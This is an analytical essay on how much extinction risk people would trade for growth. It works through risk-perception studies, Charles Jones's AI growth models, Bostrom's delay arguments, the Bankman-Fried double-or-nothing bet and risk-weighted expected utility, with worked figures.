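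Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as how new, voluntary and controllable it was. Fischhoff and colleagues found that these characteristics fell into two groups, which they called "dread risk" (catastrophic, deadly and frightening dangers) and "unknown risk" (new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood dangers). Both helped to predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit, so Starr's division into voluntary and involuntary risks captured only part of what mattered to them. Extinction would be at or near the extreme on several of these scales, so a curve drawn from everyday technologies such as bicycles and food colouring is a poor basis for estimating how much extinction risk people would accept.

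Fox-Glassman and Weber put nearly the same questions to Americans online in August 2013 and analysed the answers of 75 of them. Their ratings put the 30 technologies in much the same order as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. But benefit and acceptable risk were no longer significantly correlated (−0.19 in the group that had rated risks and −0.12 in the group that had rated benefits). Participants judged two-thirds of the current risks acceptable and a quarter too high.

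Some of the answers make poor sense as tradeoffs. The group that had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but handguns to stay about as risky as they were. This group's acceptable risk was 67.7 for handguns and 2.4 for skiing, a 28-fold difference, even though the other group considered handguns only slightly more beneficial than skiing. People may have struggled to say how many times safer an activity should be. The sample was also more diverse than the League members, and only 33 people had rated risks, so this study alone cannot show that the original relation was a fluke. Chambers (2022), in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, recommended a protocol for another replication, with added questions about the pandemic.

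### When people see no tradeoff

Each participant in the 1978 study rated either risks or benefits, so the study could not show how one person's two judgements were related. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that people who liked a technology tended to think its benefits were high and its risks low, while people who disliked it tended to think the opposite. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that actual risks and benefits probably rise together, because society tends to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. They propose that people use an "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which they judge both risks and benefits from their overall feeling about something. People may instead weigh benefits against risks and report the net result whether they are asked about risks or benefits.

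To distinguish between these explanations, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items. About half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for careful weighing. Excluding cigarettes and solar power, which had extreme ratings, the average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence for the role of feelings. Even without a time limit, 22 of 26 students tended to give lower risk ratings to the items they considered more beneficial, which matters more for anyone trying to measure an exchange rate.

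In a second experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short passage about each. Each passage described either the risks or the benefits, and made them seem high or low. After a passage about the good safety record of nuclear power, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Its benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not discuss benefits. The passages changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time, and the other rating moved in the opposite direction in 45% of those cases.

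Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Passages describing high risks lowered benefit ratings by about one point on average, and passages describing low risks raised them by about 0.7. Passages describing high benefits lowered risk ratings by about 0.6. Passages describing low benefits did not raise risk ratings, perhaps because people know that useless technologies are not usually dangerous. Given the large sample, the other three effects are good evidence that information about risk can change perceived benefit and vice versa. They do not establish that feelings cause the change because, as Efendic and colleagues point out, people might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

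Supporting or opposing a technology doesn't reveal how much extinction risk a person would accept for more growth if that person sees no tradeoff between the two. People who believe the technology would speed up growth and make extinction less likely will support it, and people who expect stagnation and greater danger will oppose it, however much risk they would accept for growth. To find out how much they would accept, an interviewer would have to offer them a choice in which growth and risk rise together, and specify both amounts. If the interviewer mentions only the growth, they have to guess the risk, and the experiments suggest that an attractive description of the growth will lower their guess.

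Specifying both amounts works only if people believe them. Suppose a person would accept up to 3.8 points of extinction risk for one more point of growth. If she likes the technology and halves any risk the interviewer mentions, she will agree to a stated risk of up to 7.6 points, and the interviewer will record twice her true exchange rate. If another interviewer begins by describing an accident, she may stop halving the risk, and her exchange rate will appear to have fallen even though only her beliefs have changed. A survey must therefore measure what people believe about the risk as well as what they choose.

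## Charles Jones's calculation of how much extinction risk AI growth would justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, calculated how much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for very fast growth from AI, instead of asking people how much they would accept. He gave the planner a utility function that economists commonly use, set to match what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. He circulated the paper in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His answers range from about 1% to more than 90%, depending mostly on assumptions about how much people value extra income, longer lives and the distant future.

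### When to switch the technology off

In the first model, a planner decides how many years, T, to run an AI. Each year of running it raises consumption per person at the rate g and exposes humanity to a hazard rate δ. Jones simplifies by having all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT) for ever, with no further growth. The planner therefore maximises

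e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

Suppose the planner considers one more year. The cost is an extra chance δ of losing everything, which comes to δ·u(c). The benefit is that consumption rises by g·c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), which comes to g·c·u′(c). Running the AI for another year makes sense as long as the cost is no greater than the benefit. Dividing both by c·u′(c) gives the rule

δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)).

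Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old has left, comes to $250,000 a year, which is about six times average consumption of around $40,000.

If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable hazard today would be 10%/6, or 1.67% a year. Jones tries hazards of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". The planner runs the AI at 1% but never starts it at 2%. For growth of 2%, the American average of the past 150 years, the limit would be 0.33% a year.

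Some current proposals would allow far more than 1.67%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may impose. The group's example is 1% a month, or about 12% a year, which Jones's rule would permit only if growth reached 72%. The cap is meant to restrain companies that might otherwise run much larger risks, so it doesn't imply that the group considers 1% a month acceptable in exchange for growth.

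### How curvature changes the answer

To find out when the planner stops, Jones needs to know how v(c) changes as people get richer. He uses the standard formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

The curvature γ determines how fast extra consumption loses value. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. When γ is above 1, ū is also a ceiling on utility, however rich people become. Jones measures consumption in multiples of today's American average and chooses ū so that v is 6 today. This makes ū equal to 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2, and 6.5 when γ = 3.

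With a hazard of 1% and growth of 10%, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10. When γ = 1, v equals 6 + ln c, so ln c must rise by 4 and consumption must grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. When γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Cumulative extinction risk |
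|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Estimates of γ around 1.5 are common, and at that value the same calculation gives 8 years, a 2.25-fold rise and an 8% risk of extinction.

The planner's preferences stay fixed in this model, but the hazard she will accept for 10% growth falls from 1.67% to 1%, because she comes to have more to lose and less use for extra income. The curvature of the utility function affects only how quickly she becomes more cautious, not whether she takes the risk at the start, since every version of the function has v = 6 today.

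The 33% figure depends on the technology's hazard as well as the planner's preferences, so it is not the most risk that a planner with γ = 1 would tolerate. If the hazard were 0.5% instead of 1%, she would run the AI for 140 years and accept a cumulative risk of 50%. As the hazard approaches zero, the cumulative risk approaches 63%, because she runs a safer machine for much longer. With γ = 2, the cumulative risk she accepts does not exceed about 5.4% at any hazard.

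### The indifference curves behind the model

A one-off gamble separates the planner's preferences from the technology. Suppose she can multiply everyone's consumption by λ, permanently and at once, but with a probability p that everyone dies instead. She is indifferent when

(1 − p) · u(λc) = u(c).

Jones does not draw these curves. The figures below come from putting his utility functions into this equation.

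| Rise in consumption | Risk worth taking, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Doubling | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 55-fold | 40% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | anything below 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

The three curves nearly coincide for small gains and separate widely for large ones. With γ = 2, today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite income adds only a sixth to the value of being alive. Doubling income provides half of that gain. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and each doubling adds the same amount of utility.

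The planner with γ = 1 would accept a 40% risk for a 55-fold rise, but in Jones's model she gets it at a risk of 33%. At 40%, the gamble is exactly as good as leaving things as they are, because a 60% chance of a utility of 10 is worth 6, the same as today. At 33%, it is worth 6.7, so she is better off taking it. She stops after 40 years because another year's risk would lower her expected utility by more than that year's growth would raise it, even though the gamble as a whole is still worth taking. If she had to keep the AI running, the cumulative risk would reach 61% after about 95 years, and she would then be no better off than without AI.

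### Infinite income and ordinary growth

Economists use the word "singularity" for growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite in a finite time. To study one, Jones built a second model in which the planner chooses once between adopting AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. People die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and Jones discounts the future by another 1% a year after allowing for births.

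For example, when γ = 2 and the total discount rate is 2%, enjoying the maximum utility of 7 forever is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Actual utility falls short of this maximum by 1/c, which shrinks as consumption c grows. The discounted shortfall totals 25 without AI, when growth is 2%, and about 8 with AI, when growth is 10%. The future is therefore worth 325 without AI and 342 with it. The planner adopts AI if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. A singularity removes the shortfall but raises the acceptable risk only to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

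With γ = 3, Jones's limits on acceptable extinction risk are 1.9% for 10% growth and 2.6% for a singularity. If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to favour values above 1.

Jones's (2025) lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, present the one-time choice as "the Oppenheimer Question" and give the acceptable risk as 33% with γ = 1 and "2% or less" with γ of 2 or 3. These figures mix his two models. The 33% is the stopping point of the first model, while the one-time calculation gives 35% for γ = 1.01. The 2% matches his result for γ = 3, but his result for γ = 2 is more than twice as high.

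Jones argues for a ceiling on the grounds that people in rich countries don't need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own. The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that a ceiling set from today's data may rise, because new medicines and other inventions may let a rich person live better than anyone could have a thousand years ago at any price. If AI raised the ceiling, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 could be well above 7%.

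The 7.1% risk justified by a singularity is about half the 14% justified by infinite income in the one-off gamble, because people who refuse AI in the second model still get richer at 2% a year and approach the ceiling, whereas those who refused the gamble stayed at today's income forever.

The first model leaves out ordinary growth. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, lets the economy grow at 2% whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. With γ = 1.01, a hazard of 1% and AI growth of 10%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the cumulative risk from 31% to 14%. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner never switches the AI on, because it now adds only eight percentage points of growth and extinction would destroy a future that was going to be richer anyway. If AI growth is 30%, the 2% available without it makes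 much less difference.

Houlden also lets the planner delay AI while researchers make it safer. He considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth of 30%. The pause helps only when utility is not very curved and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls by the larger amount. It raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers that value by around 0.4% in some others. Houlden then calculated the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported that, because of an error, his code had stopped at a good answer near its starting point instead of finding the best one overall. With the corrected code, pausing is better in some cases where the original code found that it was not. The error does not affect the fall from 37 years to 15.

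A person with a fixed indifference curve could accept a 31% risk in one situation and only 14% in another, only because the alternative to AI is better in the second. If researchers survey people about how much risk AI is worth but don't describe the world without AI, each respondent has to imagine that world for herself.

### Longer lives and larger populations

An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers what happens if it halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that people live to 200 on average.

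| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and halved mortality | Singularity and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ = 2, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halves mortality. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones described the change as a jump from 4% to "25 percent or even more". The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra income but not of extra years of life. Halving mortality lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of living at the ceiling from 350 to 467. Almost all of the increase in acceptable risk comes from lower mortality. If AI halved mortality without speeding up growth,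 the planner would still accept a risk of 26%. A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, describes this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

Jones's result relies on treating extinction as no worse than the loss of the welfare he counts. For someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as that, the highest acceptable extinction risk for 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5% with γ = 2. If mortality also halves, it falls from 29% to 17%. That is still a large risk, so the case for risking extinction for longer lives does not depend entirely on giving extinction no weight beyond the lost welfare.

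Caring more about the distant future makes the contrast more extreme. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the planner with γ = 2 accepts a risk of only 3.1% for a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged. If the singularity also halves mortality, she accepts 91%. The lower death rate makes the population grow fast enough to almost cancel the discounting, and the future with AI becomes worth more than ten times the future without it. To check whether the result depends on permanent population growth, Jones imagines a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan there doubles the number of people alive, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare accepts a risk of up to 50%.

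These results depend on valuing extra people as highly as those already alive. Houlden shows that in the first model, if running the AI makes the population grow by n a year, the planner subtracts n from the hazard. If the hazard is 1% and the population grows by more than 1%, she never has a reason to stop running the AI.

A pseudonymous blogger, harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, considers this too reckless. In harsimony's first version, AI raises population growth directly, and the acceptable risk increases in a straight line with it. Fast enough population growth would justify accepting certain extinction, and a society that applied the rule at every new invention would eventually be ruined. harsimony therefore tries versions in which each extra person adds less value than the one before. The acceptable risks, when AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2%, are:

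- 30% in Jones's original model
- 52% when AI raises population growth directly
- 36% when the value of a population rises with its logarithm
- 8% when the value of extra people falls off faster still

The published estimates of AI's extinction risk that harsimony collected have a median of 25%. A planner who believed that figure would go ahead in the first three versions and refuse in the last. The exact numbers deserve little weight. In deriving the logarithmic version, harsimony sets the starting population to 1 to simplify the algebra, reasoning that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing. But the value of extinction is fixed at zero, so adding a constant does change the acceptable risk. The logarithm of 1 is also zero, which would make today's population worth no more than an empty world. Still, two people who feel the same way about income and about their own deaths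 could have very different exchange rates because they disagree about the value of adding people to the world.

### Rich and poor

Since v(c) rises with consumption, Jones expects poor people to accept more extinction risk for growth than rich people. An extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who has little. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. A person who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept at most 0.8%. With γ = 1, the two limits are much closer, at 1.9% and 1.5%.

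People with the same income may also differ in γ. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If he is right, the risk tolerance of the people with the most control over AI is a poor guide to what everyone else would accept.

But the formula fails for the very poor. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that v should not fall below 1, because anyone would give up a year's consumption to stay alive and have that consumption. With γ = 2, v falls below 1 for anyone consuming less than about $11,400 a year, and below zero at about $5,700, which implies that death is better than life. With γ = 3, v is below 1 even at $19,000. Billions of people consume less than these amounts and plainly want to go on living. Jones is probably right that poverty makes growth more valuable, but a curve fitted to average Americans cannot measure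 how much more risk the world's poor would accept. A planner acting for humanity needs to know how much risk the poor would accept for growth as much as anyone else, because extinction would kill them too.

The planner also assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, called this naive because AI would probably benefit some people more than others. A poor person who expected none of the growth would have no reason to accept any of the risk, however much she valued extra income.

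### What the numbers rest on

Jones ties only the curve's slope at today's income to people's behaviour, through the value v = 6. That value comes from small individual risks of death, not from observed choices between growth and extinction. Such valuations can shift with the question. The person in the earlier example gave answers that implied $10 million for one small risk reduction and $1.2 million for a larger one. Her first answer would give a v of about 6 and a highest acceptable hazard of 1.67% for 10% growth, while her second would give a v of about 0.75 and a hazard of 13%.

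The shape of the curve away from today's income depends on γ, which economists estimate from choices such as how much people save and how much financial risk they take. None of these choices involve a 55-fold rise in income or the end of humanity. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same family of utility functions but doubt that they apply to extinction risk. They see no clear reason why a person's wish to spread her consumption evenly over time should determine humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They also suggest that people may tolerate individual deaths more readily than extinction, because individual deaths leave survivors who can have children.

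Their results show that the acceptable risk depends heavily on v as well as on γ. For AI growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of 45% with γ = 1, 0.28% with γ = 1.5, and about 0.001% with γ = 2. Jones's limit with γ = 2 was 4.9%, thousands of times higher, even though he assumed much slower growth. The main reason is that Growiec and Prettner do not match their utility function to the value people put on their lives. They give a person at bare subsistence a utility of zero, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With γ = 1, a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption, not far from Jones's 6. With γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. People who take slightly dangerous jobs for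 slightly higher pay value their lives at far less than that, so Jones's figures are the better guide to what γ = 2 would mean for them.

Jones's numbers seem to add something to an argument in words, though one objection in the LessWrong discussion was that they add nothing because so many of his inputs are unknown or matters of opinion. Few people would have guessed that infinite income is worth hardly more than 10% growth once utility has a ceiling, or that halving mortality is worth far more than either. Those comparisons hold for both γ = 2 and γ = 3, whereas the acceptable risk for growth alone falls by more than half when γ rises from 2 to 3.

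The commenter who called it naive to expect equal gains for everyone also thought that being willing to take a one-in-three chance of extinction was not how humans function. This would be a strong objection if Jones had claimed to describe people's choices, but he told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. His planner's preference is stable because he gives her one formula and never changes it. She would therefore pass every consistency test that real people faced in the hat, milkshake and gambling experiments, but that would not show whether real people's preferences are stable.

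A person's answers could contradict Jones's formula. If she values a year of life at six years of consumption and would accept a risk of up to 7.7% to double everyone's income, her γ is 2, and she should accept no more than 13% for a tenfold rise. If she says 28%, no value of γ fits both answers. She might have a stable utility curve with a different shape, or she might have made up each answer on the spot, and Jones's model gives no way to tell which.

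## Bostrom's delay calculation and the double-or-nothing bet

Jones tied his planner's preferences to the prices people pay for their own safety. An exchange rate can also come from a moral principle, without measuring behaviour. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) derived one from the utilitarian principle of maximising expected total well-being, which counts a happy life equally whenever someone lives it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by over 10 million years. In 2022, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried started from the same principle and seemed willing to take a 49% risk of losing the Earth for a 51% chance of doubling it.

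### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each of them, the loss would be more than ten trillion possible lives a second. If computers could run simulated minds, it would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

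These figures seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. But extinction would destroy the whole of that future, while a delay removes only a small part of it. Let P be the probability that humanity survives to settle the galaxies, L the number of years it would then flourish, and v the value of each of those years. The expected value is PvL. If a delay of d years raises the probability of survival by Δ, the delay breaks even when

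(P + Δ) · v · (L − d) = P · v · L, which gives d = ΔL / (P + Δ).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If L is one billion years, Δ is 0.01 and survival is otherwise nearly certain, d is about 10 million years. If the chance of survival is only 50%, d is nearly 20 million years. The value of each year, v, cancels out, so the trillions of lives lost every second don't affect the exchange rate.

On the same assumptions, reaching the stars one year sooner justifies an extinction risk of at most one in a billion. Fifty years of 3% growth instead of 2% would bring later incomes forward by about 25 years, which would justify a risk of one in 40 million. The person in the earlier example would accept a 3.8% risk for an extra percentage point of growth, which is about 1.5 million times as high.

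Bostrom shortens his conclusion to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" but his formula gives a very flat indifference curve, not absolute priority for survival. Someone who follows the formula would accept an extra risk of one in a trillion to gain ten years.

The rate at which risk trades against delay depends on giving distant years full weight. With a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years, so one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about one year. At 0.01% a year, the same risk is worth a delay of about a century. Bostrom says his conclusion could hold with some discounting. Safety could remain the priority at very low discount rates, but one percentage point of risk would no longer be worth a delay of 10 million years.

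The delay must also add little risk of its own. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the benefit.

### If only people now alive count

In his final section, Bostrom considers a person-affecting view, on which extinction counts only as a loss of about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive at the time. He calls this a disaster comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would not override everything else.

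But some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from radical life extension, and Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have a strong reason to want faster progress, since anyone who dies of old age first will miss it. She would have to weigh the risk of those deaths against the risk of extinction.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this choice. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries an immediate extinction risk x, life expectancy rises as long as

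(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is the break-even point in a choice between launching now and never launching, so it is not a risk Bostrom recommends. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the break-even point falls to 44%. He also sets aside future generations and says that other factors would matter to an overall judgement.

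When people can wait for the technology to become safer, the acceptable risk is often much lower. With 40 years left on average, about one person in 40 dies each year. A year's delay therefore gives each person a 2.5% chance of missing the longer life, while each percentage point of AI risk adds a 1% chance. When the AI risk is small, avoiding one percentage point of it is worth a delay of about five months. The 2003 calculation allowed a delay about 24 million times as long, mainly because it counted everyone who might ever live.

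It makes sense to keep waiting while another year of safety research removes more risk than the year costs. Bostrom's life expectancies imply these stopping points, without discounting:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

For an initial risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an optimal wait of 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 3.9 years if it cuts the risk by half each year. The risk remaining at launch is about 19% in the first case and 4% in the second. Both cases assume the same preferences, so the gap between 19% and 4% reflects how fast safety improves, not how much the person fears extinction.

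Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people should prefer earlier launch dates than people who are safe and comfortable. On his assumptions, someone with ten years left would wait about five weeks to remove one percentage point of risk, while someone with 60 years left would wait over seven months. People in the same society could therefore trade delay against risk at many different rates, even if they all had the same values and cared only about their own survival.

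In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Anyone who also cares about the loss of future generations has reason not to base policy on these numbers, though they follow from the narrower view Bostrom set out to examine.

Even someone who cares only about her own life might value the thousandth extra year less than the first. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so some of his models assign diminishing value to additional years of life.

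### A 51% chance of two Earths

Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022) contains a similar bet on the whole world. Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts the podcast, asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

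"With one caveat," he replied. He was assuming the two Earths were in "noninteracting universes", since otherwise people might have "colonized the other one anyway, eventually". When Cowen told him to hold all that constant, he added another caveat, "How do you really know that's what's happening?", but agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". He never plainly said yes, but he didn't object when Cowen concluded that he would keep playing.

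Cowen asked whether this would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence. In the St. Petersburg game, a prize doubles each time a coin lands heads, and the game ends at the first tails. The expected winnings are infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

Each round of Cowen's game multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

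| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Value if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | about 1 in 17 billion | about 34 billion | 2.00 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but there is a 99.88% chance that nothing is left. Bankman-Fried is right that an enormously valuable existence is possible, and all of the expected value comes from that possibility.

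Another round always raises the expected value, so a player who maximises it never has a reason to stop, but playing forever makes extinction certain. Maximising expected value cannot identify a best plan, because any plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds is worse than a plan to stop one round later. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he found infinite value hard to think about and did not know the right framework for it.

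### How much the benefit adds

Bostrom's utilitarian would refuse a one-in-a-million extinction risk to reach the stars ten years sooner. Bankman-Fried seemed willing to accept a 49% risk in a double-or-nothing bet. Both answers are consistent with maximising expected value because the benefits are so different. If a benefit increases the total value of the future by a fraction s, someone who maximises expected value accepts an extinction risk p as long as (1 − p)(1 + s) is greater than 1, which means p must be below s / (1 + s).

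| Benefit | Addition to total value | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same future, one year sooner | one billionth | 0.0000001% |
| The same future, 25 years sooner | 25 billionths | 0.0000025% |
| The same future, 10 million years sooner | 1% | 1% |
| Twice the value | 100% | 50% |
| Ten times the value | 900% | 90% |

Bankman-Fried's first caveat is about the difference between doubling humanity's future and reaching the same future sooner. Suppose humanity would only ever have two planets, and without the bet would settle the second a thousand years later. Winning would then add only a thousand years on one planet to a future of a billion years on each, so the highest acceptable risk would fall from 50% to about one in two million.

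A person's willingness to accept extinction risk is therefore meaningful only if we specify the benefit. Someone with the same preferences can give answers that differ by a factor of millions, depending on whether "faster growth" means reaching the same future sooner or reaching a permanently better one.

### When a second Earth adds less than the first

Someone could refuse Cowen's bet because a second Earth would be worth less to her than the first. At odds of 51 to 49, she should refuse if the second Earth adds less than 96% of the value of the first. The curvature of utility in Jones's model has a similar effect when the benefit is extra income.

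If the value of additional Earths diminishes but has no ceiling, she would still take Cowen's bet for a large enough prize, perhaps ten Earths or a million. She would refuse every prize at these odds only if no future could be worth more than about 1.96 times the present one. Diminishing value also makes her more cautious in Bostrom's case, because a few extra years add even less to a future that is already a billion years long.

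But a strict utilitarian can't easily use this argument. A person on the second Earth enjoys her life as much as she would have on the first, and to a utilitarian her happiness counts just as much however many other happy people exist. Bostrom makes this one of his conditions, though he argues that his conclusion holds even if only a significant part of what matters adds up this way. Someone who also values the first Earth for its unique history and culture has a better reason to refuse the bet, but she is no longer counting only well-being.

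### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a person can rationally refuse the bet even if she considers two Earths exactly twice as good as one. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, illustrates this with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 to 49, but Pettigrew thinks she could rationally choose the guaranteed 49.

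Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome, which the person is certain to match or exceed. It then adds each improvement, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ < u₂ < u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the total is

u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) · (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂).

If R(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person has a curved R, such as R(q) = qⁿ with n above 1, which gives less weight to the chance of doing better. With n = 1.5, Sheila treats a 50% chance as if it were 35%, so the gamble is worth only 35 species to her.

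The same person would value Cowen's bet at 2 × 0.51^1.5, or 0.73 times the value of the Earth she already has, and refuse it. Anyone with an n above about 1.03 would refuse it. She would still accept an extinction risk of up to 37% if survival guaranteed a doubling of value. For Bostrom's one-year gain, her limit would fall from one in a billion to one in 1.5 billion. Moderate risk aversion therefore changes the acceptable risk much less than the size of the benefit does.

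Buchak's theory rejects independence, so it changes the formula for the indifference curve. When extinction is the worst outcome, the curve satisfies (1 − p)ⁿV(g) = constant. With n = 1.5, the person who would otherwise accept 3.8 points of risk for one more point of growth accepts only 2.6. Her values and beliefs are the same, so the lower rate reflects only her attitude to risk.

One objection to the theory is that a risk-averse person may choose badly when she faces several decisions. Suppose Sheila can also choose, for another day, between seeing 49 species for certain and a gamble in which she sees 100 exactly when the first gamble would show her none. If she considers each choice separately, she takes the safe option twice and sees 98 species. If she had taken both gambles, she would have been certain to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows she will face both choices, she will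 plan for them together and take both gambles. But then her answer to one question depends on which other questions she expects, so a survey might record a different exchange rate if it presents risks one at a time than if it presents them together.

### When extinction is the safe option

Risk aversion makes people less willing to risk extinction as long as extinction is the worst outcome. Pettigrew considers a worse one, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery. He compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to bring about a painless extinction. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life. The last two columns show how a donation changes each probability, in units of one in ten billion.

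| Future | Value | Current probability | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹³ | about 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in a thousand | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

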